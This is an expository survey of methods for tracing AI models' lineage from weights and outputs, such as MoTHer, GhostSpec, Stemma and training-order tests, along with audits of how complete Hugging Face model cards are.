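Missing or false lineage can in many cases be recovered from the models themselves, at least in part. A derivative keeps measurable traces of its parent in its weights and answers, and researchers have built tests for both. These tests are needed because at most about one model in five had a card that named its true parent in 2024. The most accurate weight-based method described below identifies the declared parent about four times in five. Tests that use only a model's answers can often show that two models are related, but most can't show which came first.

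### Why a derivative stays close to its parent

A root model's weights start as random values, so two root models with the same architecture end up with very different numbers in the same positions, even if they learned from similar data. A fine-tune starts from its parent's finished weights, so it stays close to them. A researcher can measure the distance between two models by subtracting their weights position by position, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. This distance is small for a parent and its fine-tune and large for two unrelated models.

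The order of the weights also helps identify related models. The neurons in a layer (the units that each combine the layer's inputs) can appear in any order without changing what the network computes, and unrelated models end up with different orders. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fine-tuning doesn't change the order, so researchers can compare the weights of a whole family position by position.

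Weight distance also grows with each generation. In the paper where they counted uninformative cards, Horwitz and colleagues built a family of 21 models spanning three generations. The weight distance between two models correlated at 0.99 with the number of links separating them.

An adapter that has been added into the parent's weights leaves a more specific trace. If the thin table *B* has 8 columns, the difference between parent and derivative has rank 8 at most, meaning that all its columns are combinations of 8 columns. The difference between two siblings made with ranks 8 and 16 has rank 24 at most. In families whose adapters had varying ranks, comparing ranks recovered every link, while ordinary distance recovered 78%.

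### From distances to a family tree

To recover a tree, a researcher first records the distance between every pair of models in a table called a distance matrix. A clustering program then groups models that are close together into families. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on 105 image models with the same architecture but five unrelated roots, and the program sorted every model correctly. However, they had told it there were five families, a number nobody would know for a whole hub.

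Distance can't show which of two models came first, because it is the same in both directions. The researchers' method, MoTHer (from "model tree heritage"), takes the direction from a statistic called kurtosis, which measures how many values lie unusually far from the average. For the weights *w* in a layer with average *μ*, it is:

average of (*w* − *μ*)⁴ ÷ [average of (*w* − *μ*)²]²

MoTHer calculates the kurtosis of the weights in each layer of a model and adds up the results. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve of any width and rises with more outliers. In the training runs that Horwitz and colleagues examined, the total rose while a model learned from broad data and fell almost steadily while it specialised in a narrow task. They suggest, only as an intuition, that broad data needs a more diverse set of weights. If two models are a parent and a specialised fine-tune, the one with the higher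 total is probably the parent. If the second model was instead trained further on broad data, the parent is probably the one with the lower total, so the user has to know which kind of training each model had.

MoTHer then gives every possible link a weight, which is the distance between the two models plus a penalty if the scores suggest the opposite direction. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance in the matrix. Finally, an algorithm finds the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight in which one model has no parent, every other model has exactly one, and there are no loops.

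Suppose that three specialised models, X, Y and Z, have no cards. The distance is 2 between X and Y, 3 between Y and Z, and 4 between X and Z. Their kurtosis scores are 5.2, 4.9 and 4.4. The nine cells of the distance matrix, with zeros for each model's distance to itself, average 2, so the penalty is 0.6. Nine trees are possible, and these are the four cheapest:

| Tree | Cost of the links | Total |
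|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 2 + 3 | 5.0 |
| Y → X and Y → Z | 2.6 + 3 | 5.6 |
| X → Y and X → Z | 2 + 4 | 6.0 |
| Z → Y → X | 3.6 + 2.6 | 6.2 |

MoTHer would choose the first tree. Without the penalty, three of the four trees would tie at 5, because distance shows only that Y sits between the other two. If X's and Y's scores were swapped, the algorithm would make Y the root. The placement of links is therefore much more reliable than their direction, which can depend on a small difference between two scores.

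MoTHer recovered 94% of the links between full fine-tunes on image models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, and 83% when the families mixed full fine-tunes with adapters. The researchers also tried it on five early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose cards describe their lineage. It got three of the four links right but placed version 1.4 below version 1.3, although the two are siblings.

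### Real families on the hub

Public model families are less tidy than those researchers create for experiments. They contain exact copies, dozens of quantised versions, merges and long series of near-identical models. Horwitz and colleagues' 2025 Atlas method deals with these by adding assumptions based on more than 400,000 documented links on Hugging Face.

The first is that parents are older than their derivatives. In 99.73% of the documented pairs, the parent was uploaded first, so the method drops kurtosis and looks for a model's parent only among earlier uploads. If X, Y and Z had been uploaded in that order, the dates would have ruled out every tree with Y or Z as its root.

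The method also assumes that quantised models have no derivatives, which was true of 99.41% of them. Without this rule, it would be hard to tell whether a quantised copy or its original was another model's parent, because the two are almost equally far from every other model. The method identifies quantised copies by their lower precision and small number of distinct values. Among exact duplicates, it likewise keeps only one as a possible parent.

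Some groups of close relatives are successive checkpoints from one training run, each the parent of the next. Others are siblings that a developer made from one parent with slightly different settings, and these can be closer to each other than to the parent. The method distinguishes the two cases using a model's five nearest neighbours. If the neighbours with the most similar weights also have the closest upload dates, it treats them as a series and picks the nearest earlier model as the parent. Otherwise it picks the oldest neighbour.

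For merges, the method mostly takes the parents from the model card, where the card names them, rather than recovering them from the models. Cards written by merging software usually name the parents.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the result on three families and compared it with MoTHer and with a simple guess that every model descends from whichever parent has the most derivatives:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
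|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 78.87% | 80.44% | 85.10% |
| MoTHer | 32.81% | 19.32% | 50.51% |
| Most popular parent | 15.03% | 25.00% | 36.75% |

MoTHer did worse on the Llama family than the simple guess, despite its good results in the laboratory. Much of the Atlas method's advantage on Llama came from its rule about quantised models, without which its accuracy fell to 36.59%. Leaving out dates lowered its accuracy by less than five percentage points in each family. Treating duplicates separately made the method less accurate on Stable Diffusion, where removing that rule raised accuracy to 88.76%.

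These percentages measure agreement with the hub's records, which the researchers had supplemented by hand. If an uploader named the root instead of the parent, the method is marked wrong for finding the true parent. The rules can also pick the wrong parent. Snider and Virgil's modified Gemma models, for example, descend from a copy of Google's model under another account. If that copy is exact, the method would skip it and name Google's model as their parent. It would make a similar mistake with any fine-tune of one of Unsloth's quantised copies.

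With an error rate of one in five per link, the method would get all three links of a three-step lineage right only about half the time, if errors were independent. That is still far more useful than an empty field, and I would treat the output as good leads for someone to check.

Computing power is another constraint. The method speeds up each comparison by using 100 neurons instead of the whole model, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, and the roughly 3.2 million models on the hub would form about five trillion pairs. Sorting the models by architecture first would remove most of those pairs.

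Some parent models can't be compared because they are no longer on the hub, including 1,612 of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified. The disappearance of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository left 3,038 broken references, and the researchers added it back to their graph by hand. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the merged weights of several adapters can be enough to reconstruct the weights of their shared parent.

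### Signatures that survive changes to the weights

Direct comparison fails if the weights no longer line up, for instance because someone has removed layers or rearranged the weights without changing what the model computes. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signature, GhostSpec, that doesn't depend on the positions of individual weights.

GhostSpec uses a language model's attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others. Each layer contains four tables of weights, called query, key, value and output. GhostSpec multiplies the query table by the key table and the value table by the output table. Certain rearrangements change all four tables but leave these two products unchanged, because a change in one table cancels a matching change in its partner.

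The method then computes the singular values of each product, which measure how strongly a table stretches its input along each main direction. Earlier research found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values, while the large ones come from the original training. GhostSpec therefore keeps the large values and compares them layer by layer. If one model has fewer layers, it searches for the best alignment between the two models' layers.

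Wang and colleagues tested this on 55 pairs of models. Llama-2-7b scored 0.98 out of 1 with Vicuna, one of its fine-tunes, and 0.89 with a derivative pruned to 1.3 billion weights. Among unrelated models, it scored 0.00 with Qwen2.5-7B but 0.50 with OPT-6.7b. Two versions of the method achieved F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses, of 0.987 and 0.973. These correspond to one and two mistakes on the 55 pairs.

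The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on those same 55 pairs, so error rates on new models would probably be higher. They also found it hard to disguise a small Llama model without damaging its performance, though one small model is limited evidence. The score is the same in both directions, so it can show that two models are related but not which one was copied from the other.

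### Tests that see only answers

Many companies offer a model through a website or a programming interface and keep the weights private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation that needs only the models' output text. The tester gives the suspect model and a possible parent the same random text fragments, chosen so that the next word is hard to predict, and counts how often both models continue with the same token (a word or part of a word).

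Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the tester repeats the comparison with control models, which resemble the possible parent but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more than with a given control. The tester reports a match only after rejecting this hypothesis for every control, and uses stricter thresholds when there are more controls.

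For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 52% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 41%. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. If the figures were 43% and 41%, the gap would occur by chance almost one time in five, and the test would report no match.

Nikolić and colleagues applied the test to two collections of popular models from Hugging Face, which together contained 483 derivatives. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the test's matches were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives (its recall). When the tester was testing for one particular parent, precision was close to 100%.

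Surprisingly, the test became less precise when it used more prompts. With 10,000 prompts, a difference between 43% and 41% would be significant, but one that small may only mean that two developers trained on similar data. The test rules out chance as the cause of a resemblance, but the tester still has to decide whether descent is the best explanation.

That decision depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of reported matches were correct in the collection of general-purpose models, but fewer than 10% were correct in the collection that also had specialised models. Two medical models may well agree with each other more than either does with a general chatbot, so a tester who suspects one of copying the other needs other medical models as controls.

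To reduce coincidental agreement, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for multiple-choice questions that the source model answers confidently and wrongly, with the same answer however the options are ordered, and that unrelated models seldom answer the same way. A suspect model that shares many of these mistakes is probably related to the source. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use inherited variants to work out which copy came from which.

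In one illustration, an instruction-tuned derivative of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its source on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model did so on 21. On 40 questions that Stemma selected, the counts were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. The tester needs the source model's scores for each possible answer but only text from the suspect, which suits a developer checking whether someone else's service runs on the developer's model.

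### Tests based on training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of test, which does not require knowing how similar unrelated models normally are. It uses the tendency of language models to retain recent training examples slightly better than older ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and an independent model has no connection with the resulting order. If a suspect model predicts the later examples in a developer's shuffled sequence better than the earlier ones, it very probably descends from that training run.

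The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of many training passages and checks whether passages later in the training order get higher probabilities. This gives a p-value, the chance that an unconnected model would show at least as strong a pattern. Because the training order was shuffled at random, the p-value is exact whatever the data contained. If two developers trained on the same documents in different orders, the test would wrongly link their models no more often than its stated error rate.

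Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, and found p-values of 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six. The pattern is very faint, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tests used between 100,000 and 5 million tokens of training text per model.

The same test found what looks like an error in a root model's documentation. The card for pythia-2.8b-deduped says it was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the model's probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so such an error could have affected their conclusions.

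The main obstacle is that the tester needs the ordered training data, which few developers publish. A developer could run the test privately, but outsiders would have to trust its result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test also links a suspect model to a training run. Every descendant of a root model shares that run, so the test can identify the root without identifying the parent.

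### Rebuilding a tree from probabilities

Recovering the parent requires knowing which model was derived from which, and output comparisons don't show this. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., November 2026) infers the direction from log-likelihoods, which measure how much probability a model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's examples, and models later derived from the fine-tuned model inherit some of the increase.

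Suppose that M is a fine-tune of root R on mathematics, and S is a fine-tune of M on summarising. Compared with M, S has improved on one task, summarising. Compared with R, it has improved on two. If S were the parent of M, the step from S to M would have made summarising worse. The method, TRACE-Edge, gives each possible link a score that is high only when there is one clear improvement and nothing else has changed much:

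largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, largest loss)

If S gains 0.8 on summaries relative to M, the link from M to S scores 0.8. If M gained 0.6 on mathematics relative to R, the link from R to S scores only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. TRACE-Edge found the right parent for 74.0% of the models with the training examples, and for 55.8% with other examples of the same tasks. Attaching every model to the root would have been right for 31.7%. A simpler version reached 83.7% with the training examples but fell to 50.0% without them. On the same trees, comparing the distances between the models' weights recovered every link, though not its direction, which shows how much information is lost when the weights are private.

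The experiment was also easier than recovering lineage on a real hub. The tester knew the root and the full list of tasks, each model had learned exactly one task from its parent, and there were no merges or missing generations. If a model's parent is missing, TRACE-Edge must still choose one from the models present, so it would attach the model to a grandparent or a sibling without warning. MoTHer has the same weakness.

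### One suspect and thousands of candidates

A low error rate for one comparison can produce many false matches in a large search. Suppose a platform uses Stemma, at the setting that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, to compare a new model with 1,000 candidates, one of which is the true parent. It would usually flag the parent, along with about ten unrelated models, so over 90% of the flagged candidates would be wrong. A search of the entire hub would flag more than 30,000 unrelated models.

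In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied each of several older tests to one candidate after another and found that the list of supposed parents grew with the number of candidates. The tests did worst when the true parent wasn't among the candidates, which is likely on a hub with missing models.

Their alternative compares all the candidates together. It finds the one closest to the suspect and tests whether it stands out from the rest by more than chance would explain. If so, the method adds that candidate to a list, removes it from the pool and repeats the test until no remaining candidate stands out, so the list can contain several ancestors or none. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both 96% of the time, and the list averaged 2.1 candidates.

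At the 95% setting, the method is mathematically guaranteed to list every true ancestor at least 95% of the time, provided the tester uses enough prompts. The experiments used 100,000, and coverage could fall short with far fewer. The guarantee doesn't mean that each model on the list has a 95% chance of being an ancestor. The lists in the experiments were short, which suggests they included few false ancestors, but the largest pool had only 100 candidates.

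The training-order test works better when many models are compared. A standard correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. If a developer checked all 3.2 million models on the hub against its own training run, a p-value of 1 in 100 million would become 0.03, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. Querying that many models would be very expensive, so a cheaper test would have to narrow the candidates first. Anyone using such evidence to hold a company responsible should also ask how many models the accuser compared before finding a match.

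### Merges, distillation and heavy retraining

Existing methods can only partly recover a merged model's lineage. GhostSpec measured a similarity of 0.98 between Llama-2-7b and a merge involving it, so it can detect a parent's contribution. Identifying all the parents is harder. MoTHer and TRACE-Edge allow only one parent per model, and the Atlas method copies the list of parents from the model card, including any omissions.

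Comparing weights does not reveal distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's answers, and Horwitz and colleagues list distillation among the unsolved problems. Tests based on models' answers may detect a resemblance, but it can easily be mistaken for descent. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real derivative. Similarity alone would not be enough to apply a licence that treats fine-tuning and distillation differently.

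Retraining gradually weakens every trace, since a developer who trains a derivative for long enough comes close to making a new model. But traces can survive a lot of training. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of training, although they needed 64 million tokens of queries. They needed 256 million for a later version that had trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens. The three Pythia fine-tunes with the weakest results had become much worse than their root model at predicting ordinary text.

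### Pangu and Qwen

In their July 2025 paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. They compared statistics of the attention weights in each layer and found that the two models followed a very similar pattern.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation. It said it had not made the model by further training another company's, and had designed the architecture itself for Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code, with the notices the licences required. Shared code could explain a similar architecture but wouldn't by itself give two models similar weights, so the argument depends on how often independent models resemble each other this much.

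Wang and colleagues later applied GhostSpec to the case. Of the models they compared, Pangu was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and its fine-tune OpenMath-Nemotron-14B. Pangu's similarity to unrelated models such as Llama-2-13b was negligible. They concluded that the result indicated a potential connection, but that confirming it would take more evidence.

That caution seems right to me. The second analysis makes coincidence less likely, but both analyses rely on attention weights, so they are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues set their thresholds on pairs involving Llama and Mistral models, and one unrelated pair in that set scored 0.50. With only a handful of models compared, we also can't tell how many others would score as high. The published evidence makes Huawei's account harder to accept but doesn't establish that it is false.

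Any better evidence would have to come from Huawei or Alibaba. Because Huawei released Pangu's weights, Alibaba could test them against the order of Qwen's training data, with a known risk of false accusation. Huawei could publish early checkpoints and logs from Pangu's training, which would show whether training started from random weights or a finished model.

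## How complete are model cards?

Most model cards leave out most of what Mitchell and colleagues recommended in 2018. Many cards describe the model's training, but far fewer cover its limitations, test results or risks. Someone who traces a derivative to its parent may therefore find little documentation there. Published figures for the share of cards that discuss risks in some form range from 0.3% to about 60%. Much of that spread comes from which cards the researchers chose and what they counted.

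### A score of 54 out of 100

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started with 2.94 million Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They generated an AI bill of materials for each one, using a program from the software security organisation OWASP. The program collects what it can find in a model's card, metadata and configuration files, puts it in a standard format and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31.

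The program sorts the possible fields into five categories, each worth a fixed number of points:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × points available

final score = sum of the category scores × penalty factor

The penalty takes off 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing. It takes off 10% if two or three "critical" fields are missing, and 20% if four or more are. The table shows the average coverage of each category, the lowest coverage of any model, and the points for that lowest coverage.

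| Category | Points available | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Points at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic information | 20 | 81.75% | 71.5% | 14.3 |
| Model-card fields | 30 | 19.51% | 6% | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 50% | 5.0 |

The last column adds up to 49.1. The 5% penalty reduces that to 46.6, which matches the lowest score in the study. A model can therefore get the sample's lowest score in every category and still receive nearly half the marks.

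Models earn many of these points regardless of what is in their cards. The program itself supplies some of the required fields, including the name and version number of the inventory's format. In the metadata category, nearly every model had the same two of the five fields. The basic information includes the model's name, type and address, which any repository has. The only basic field that varied much was the licence, which was present for 73% of models.

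The program also seems to miss information that people include in model cards. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and metrics, were empty in all 97,940 inventories. This can't be right, because researchers who read cards by hand have found sections on intended use in many of them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. They also found that nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) were more than placeholder text.

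Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) report in *ES-Trace* that, for a version of OLMo 2 7B, the OWASP program found the technical paper but listed energy consumption as missing, even though the technical paper puts the energy used in pretraining at 131 megawatt-hours.

The average of 54.31 therefore doesn't mean that a typical card is half complete. The 19.51% for model-card fields is a better measure of card completeness, but it also combines different kinds of fields. The two most common are the tokenizer class and the vocabulary size, technical settings that the program can presumably read from a configuration file. Fields that depend more on what the uploader wrote were rarer. Training datasets appeared in 39% of the inventories, technical limitations in 17% and safety risks in 10%. Energy consumption appeared in 19 of the 97,940 inventories.

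Even these rates probably overstate how complete model cards are across the hub, because the study left out models with few downloads. Stalnaker and colleagues had earlier counted across all models and found that a far smaller share listed datasets.

Model cards that include one kind of information also tend to include others. Among models that listed both a paper and a dataset, 49% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that listed neither. However, of 2,216 models with a paper and a dataset but no licence, 84% had an entry for limitations, more than twice the rate for similar models with a licence. People who forget the licence are unlikely to be unusually candid about limitations, so many of these cards may share a template.

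### Which sections people fill in

The best-known audit of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covered all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models received 90.5% of downloads. The audit sorted each card's sections by topic, using keywords in the headings and text. For example, a mention of CO2 put a section under environmental impact.

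| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The cards of the top 100 models were also much longer, averaging 521 words against 191 for all cards. Popular and ordinary models differed little in how often their cards had a training section. They differed mainly in the sections that would help someone decide whether to use the model.

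Software wrote some of the sections. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 were stock text from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two tools that train a model and write part of its card. Training sections became more common over the period, while most other kinds appeared in a smaller share of cards.

Some of the limitations sections discussed inheritance. In one, the maker of a model built on BERT warned that it might share BERT's biases. A warning like this is useful, but it only repeats what the maker knew about the parent model and doesn't show whether further training reduced or increased those biases.

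A later scan found no great improvement since Liang and colleagues collected their data four years ago. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 models from June 2024 that were ready to use, whether or not they had a card. They found evaluation results or methods for 15.9%, risks or limitations for 2.2% and carbon emissions for 0.7%. About one in a thousand had all three.

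They also looked at 789 models that had competed on Hugging Face's language model leaderboard and had public training data. Cards for higher-scoring models were less likely to discuss risks. After adjusting for model size, popularity and other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of any risk documentation.

### Empty headings and vague answers

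Keyword searches are poor at distinguishing useful sections from empty ones. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) compared each section's heading with the text below it in a random sample of 378 cards from July 2022. They found a heading for intended use in 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of all cards had nothing under that heading, so only about one in five had any text on the subject. The pattern for training data was similar. In 21.6% of cards, the text under "model details" was about something else.

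Only one of the 378 cards had a section on ethical considerations. As an example of a card without one, the researchers cite the card for a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president. They point out that anyone who used such a model in a product might face legal trouble.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, set out to judge how accurately and clearly people had documented their models, but gave this up because raters disagreed. Instead they wrote 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a document contained a given kind of information, and one researcher applied them by hand to 132 documents: 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models, 24 model cards from GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub pages that didn't mention model cards.

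Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Of all the documents, 32% named uses to avoid and 35% discussed ethics or bias, but fewer than 10% backed up an ethical point with measurements. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias. On average, those 50 cards contained about as much information as the GitHub pages whose authors had never mentioned model cards. Hugging Face had labeled every README file "Model card", but the label alone seems to have done little to make the documentation more complete.

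A vague answer can also satisfy a yes-or-no question. More than half of the documents gave some description of the inputs their model could handle, but most of these descriptions were very vague. One card described its model as a Dutch BERT model, which suggests that it handles Dutch text but not whether it suits news, reviews or transcribed speech. By contrast, Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, specifies the image size and warns that the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden.

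Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards' coverage of each of 11 topics as detailed, superficial or absent. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Around 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias and fairness, though often without detail. These are by far the highest rates in any of the audits. Mamirov and colleagues chose the cards to span many types and sizes of model but don't describe a random draw, so the sample may well over-represent carefully documented releases.

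García-Barceló and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest count of ethics sections in model cards. They found one in 16.8% of 61,665 cards, according to Xu and colleagues, who cite the study. The common topics were responsible use, bias and fairness, and risk and safety.

### Why the percentages differ

The audits give very different answers to what sounds like one question, how many cards discuss a model's risks or limitations:

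| Audit | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards | A section on ethical considerations | 0.3% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, with or without a card | Text on risks, bias or limitations, excluding placeholders | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A limitations field that the program could fill | 16.7% |
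| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111 cards | A limitations section, found by keywords | 17.4% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents, many from companies or for popular models | Any discussion of ethics or bias, judged by a person | 35% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards | Any mention of bias and fairness | about 60% |

The two figures differ partly because they have different denominators. Liang and colleagues' 17.4% is a share of model cards, and only 43% of models had one, so it amounts to about 7.5% of all models. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2.2% is already a share of models. On the same basis, the first figure is three or four times the second, not eight times.

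Much of the remaining gap probably comes from templates. Some training software creates cards with "More information needed" under every recommended heading. Chakraborti and colleagues removed such text before counting. They report that this left far less risk documentation than Liang and colleagues found, even with both figures on the same basis.

Model cards look much more complete in a sample of heavily downloaded models than in a random sample. Both samples are reasonable, but the first shows what documentation comes with a typical download, while the second shows what a typical uploader writes. In Liang and colleagues' data, the top 100 cards are more than twice as likely as cards overall to cover limitations, and three times as likely to cover evaluation.

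Estimates of completeness also depend on how the cards are read. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, including 97 for information about usage. Anyone designing a keyword search has to anticipate all of these. Liang and colleagues searched the text as well as the headings and sorted 89.5% of sections, but they had first removed tables, where many makers put their test results. Human readers can recognise an unusual heading or a result in a table, but they can only read a few hundred cards.

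For a typical model on the hub, the low figures are the better guide. Someone choosing among well-known models will usually find more.

### Information in other documents

Developers may leave information out of a card because it is in a paper. Bhat and colleagues found that 45 of their 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising the main points. They counted that information as missing because, in their view, readers of a card should not have to look for it elsewhere.

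To measure how much the choice matters, Xu and colleagues examined 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers, for 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as privacy, licensing, fair wages and emissions. For each aspect, a language model answered five questions about a document, starting with whether the document mentioned the aspect and ending with whether it gave something a reader could verify, such as a link or a figure. The score was the number of yes answers before the first no.

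The cards alone averaged 1.77 out of 5. When the researchers added the papers, dataset cards and other documents that the cards linked to, and took the best score for each aspect, the average rose to 2.82. The average score for emissions rose from 0.19 to 1.35. Hugging Face has a metadata field for emissions, but none of the 26 cards used it, even though some of the papers gave figures.

Reading only the cards could also reverse the apparent trend in disclosure. Among large changes between successive releases, the cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, but with the linked documents included, the count was 7 declines and 16 improvements. Developers had apparently moved some information from the cards to linked documents instead of dropping it.

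These models mostly come from companies and research institutes that publish papers, so following links would do much less for most derivatives.

### Filled in but wrong

Most of these audits checked whether a card covered a topic, and the more demanding ones also considered how specific the text was. None systematically checked whether the information was true, so a detailed but false statement would score well on either measure. The card for pythia-2.8b-deduped, for instance, would get credit for naming its training dataset, even though it apparently names the wrong version.

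Documentation can also describe a different model from the one it accompanies. Xu and colleagues found models that linked to documents about another variant or release. The metadata for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 points to a paper on DeepSeekMoE, a technique the model uses, and the technical report for Olmo 3.1 is the one for Olmo 3. A reader who took a test result or an emissions figure from such a paper could easily attribute it to the wrong model. If an uploader copies the parent model's card in full, the copy gets the same completeness score as the original. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score in Erfan and colleagues' study were redistributed or quantised versions of well-known models.

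### Do fuller cards make a difference?

The only experiment in these studies on the effect of better cards measured downloads. Liang and colleagues chose 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes and produced about 600 words. They uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. For comparison they followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The estimated effect is:

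(change for models with new cards) − (change for comparison models)

In the first batch (26 models), downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and by 2.4% without them, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch (16 models), downloads rose by 29.0% with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving. With so few models, a surge of interest in two or three could account for much of the second result. A moderate effect is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

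More recent evidence shows only that fuller cards and popularity go together. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the least downloaded four-fifths. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and to papers. But the groups overlapped a good deal, and a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group only about 65% of the time.

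A clear card may attract users, but makers of popular models also have a reason to improve their cards, and large companies have both more users and more staff to write documentation. Wu and colleagues therefore treat their results as associations.

Downloads are an odd measure of a model card's quality, because Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to help people avoid using a model where it would fail. A good card should therefore sometimes discourage a reader from downloading the model. Neither study measured whether people with a fuller card chose a more suitable model or noticed a limitation in time.

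## How much of a derivative's card is copied or generated?

No published study appears to have counted how many derivatives' cards repeat the parent's test results without testing the derivative itself. Researchers have used cruder measures, finding that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have a card with a phrase that marks automatic generation. Copying seems most common among quantised models, but the evidence comes mostly from individual cards.

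### Copies, links, generated text and new text

Quantised versions of Meta's Llama models show most of the ways to fill a card. TheBloke's card for Llama 2 7B starts with new text on the file format, the quantisation methods and how to run the files. Meta's own card follows under the heading "Original model card: Meta's Llama 2 7B". The quantised model's page therefore repeats benchmark scores that Meta measured on the full-precision weights, though the heading makes clear that the copied card is Meta's.

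The card for another quantised copy, *Llama 2 13B Chat GGUF model*, adds only a link to the original and a line giving the quantisation setting before Meta's text. The copied text includes the sentence "This is the repository for the 13B fine-tuned model" and an instruction to accept the licence on Meta's website before requesting access "here". Both passages refer to Meta's repository, not the copy.

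People also copy derivatives' cards. Text from TheBloke's card for a version of *Llama 2 7B Chat* in GPTQ, a format for graphics processors, also appears in another account's repository. The text refers readers to a list of several variants further down the page, but that list may not match the files in the second repository.

The maker can instead link to the parent's card. GaiaNet's card for *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF* names the original model and gives the prompt format, the context length and the version of the conversion software. It leaves out test results, which avoids misleading readers, but they have to go to Meta's page for almost everything else. The parent had 268 quantised copies at the time, and each uploader had to decide separately what to put on the page.

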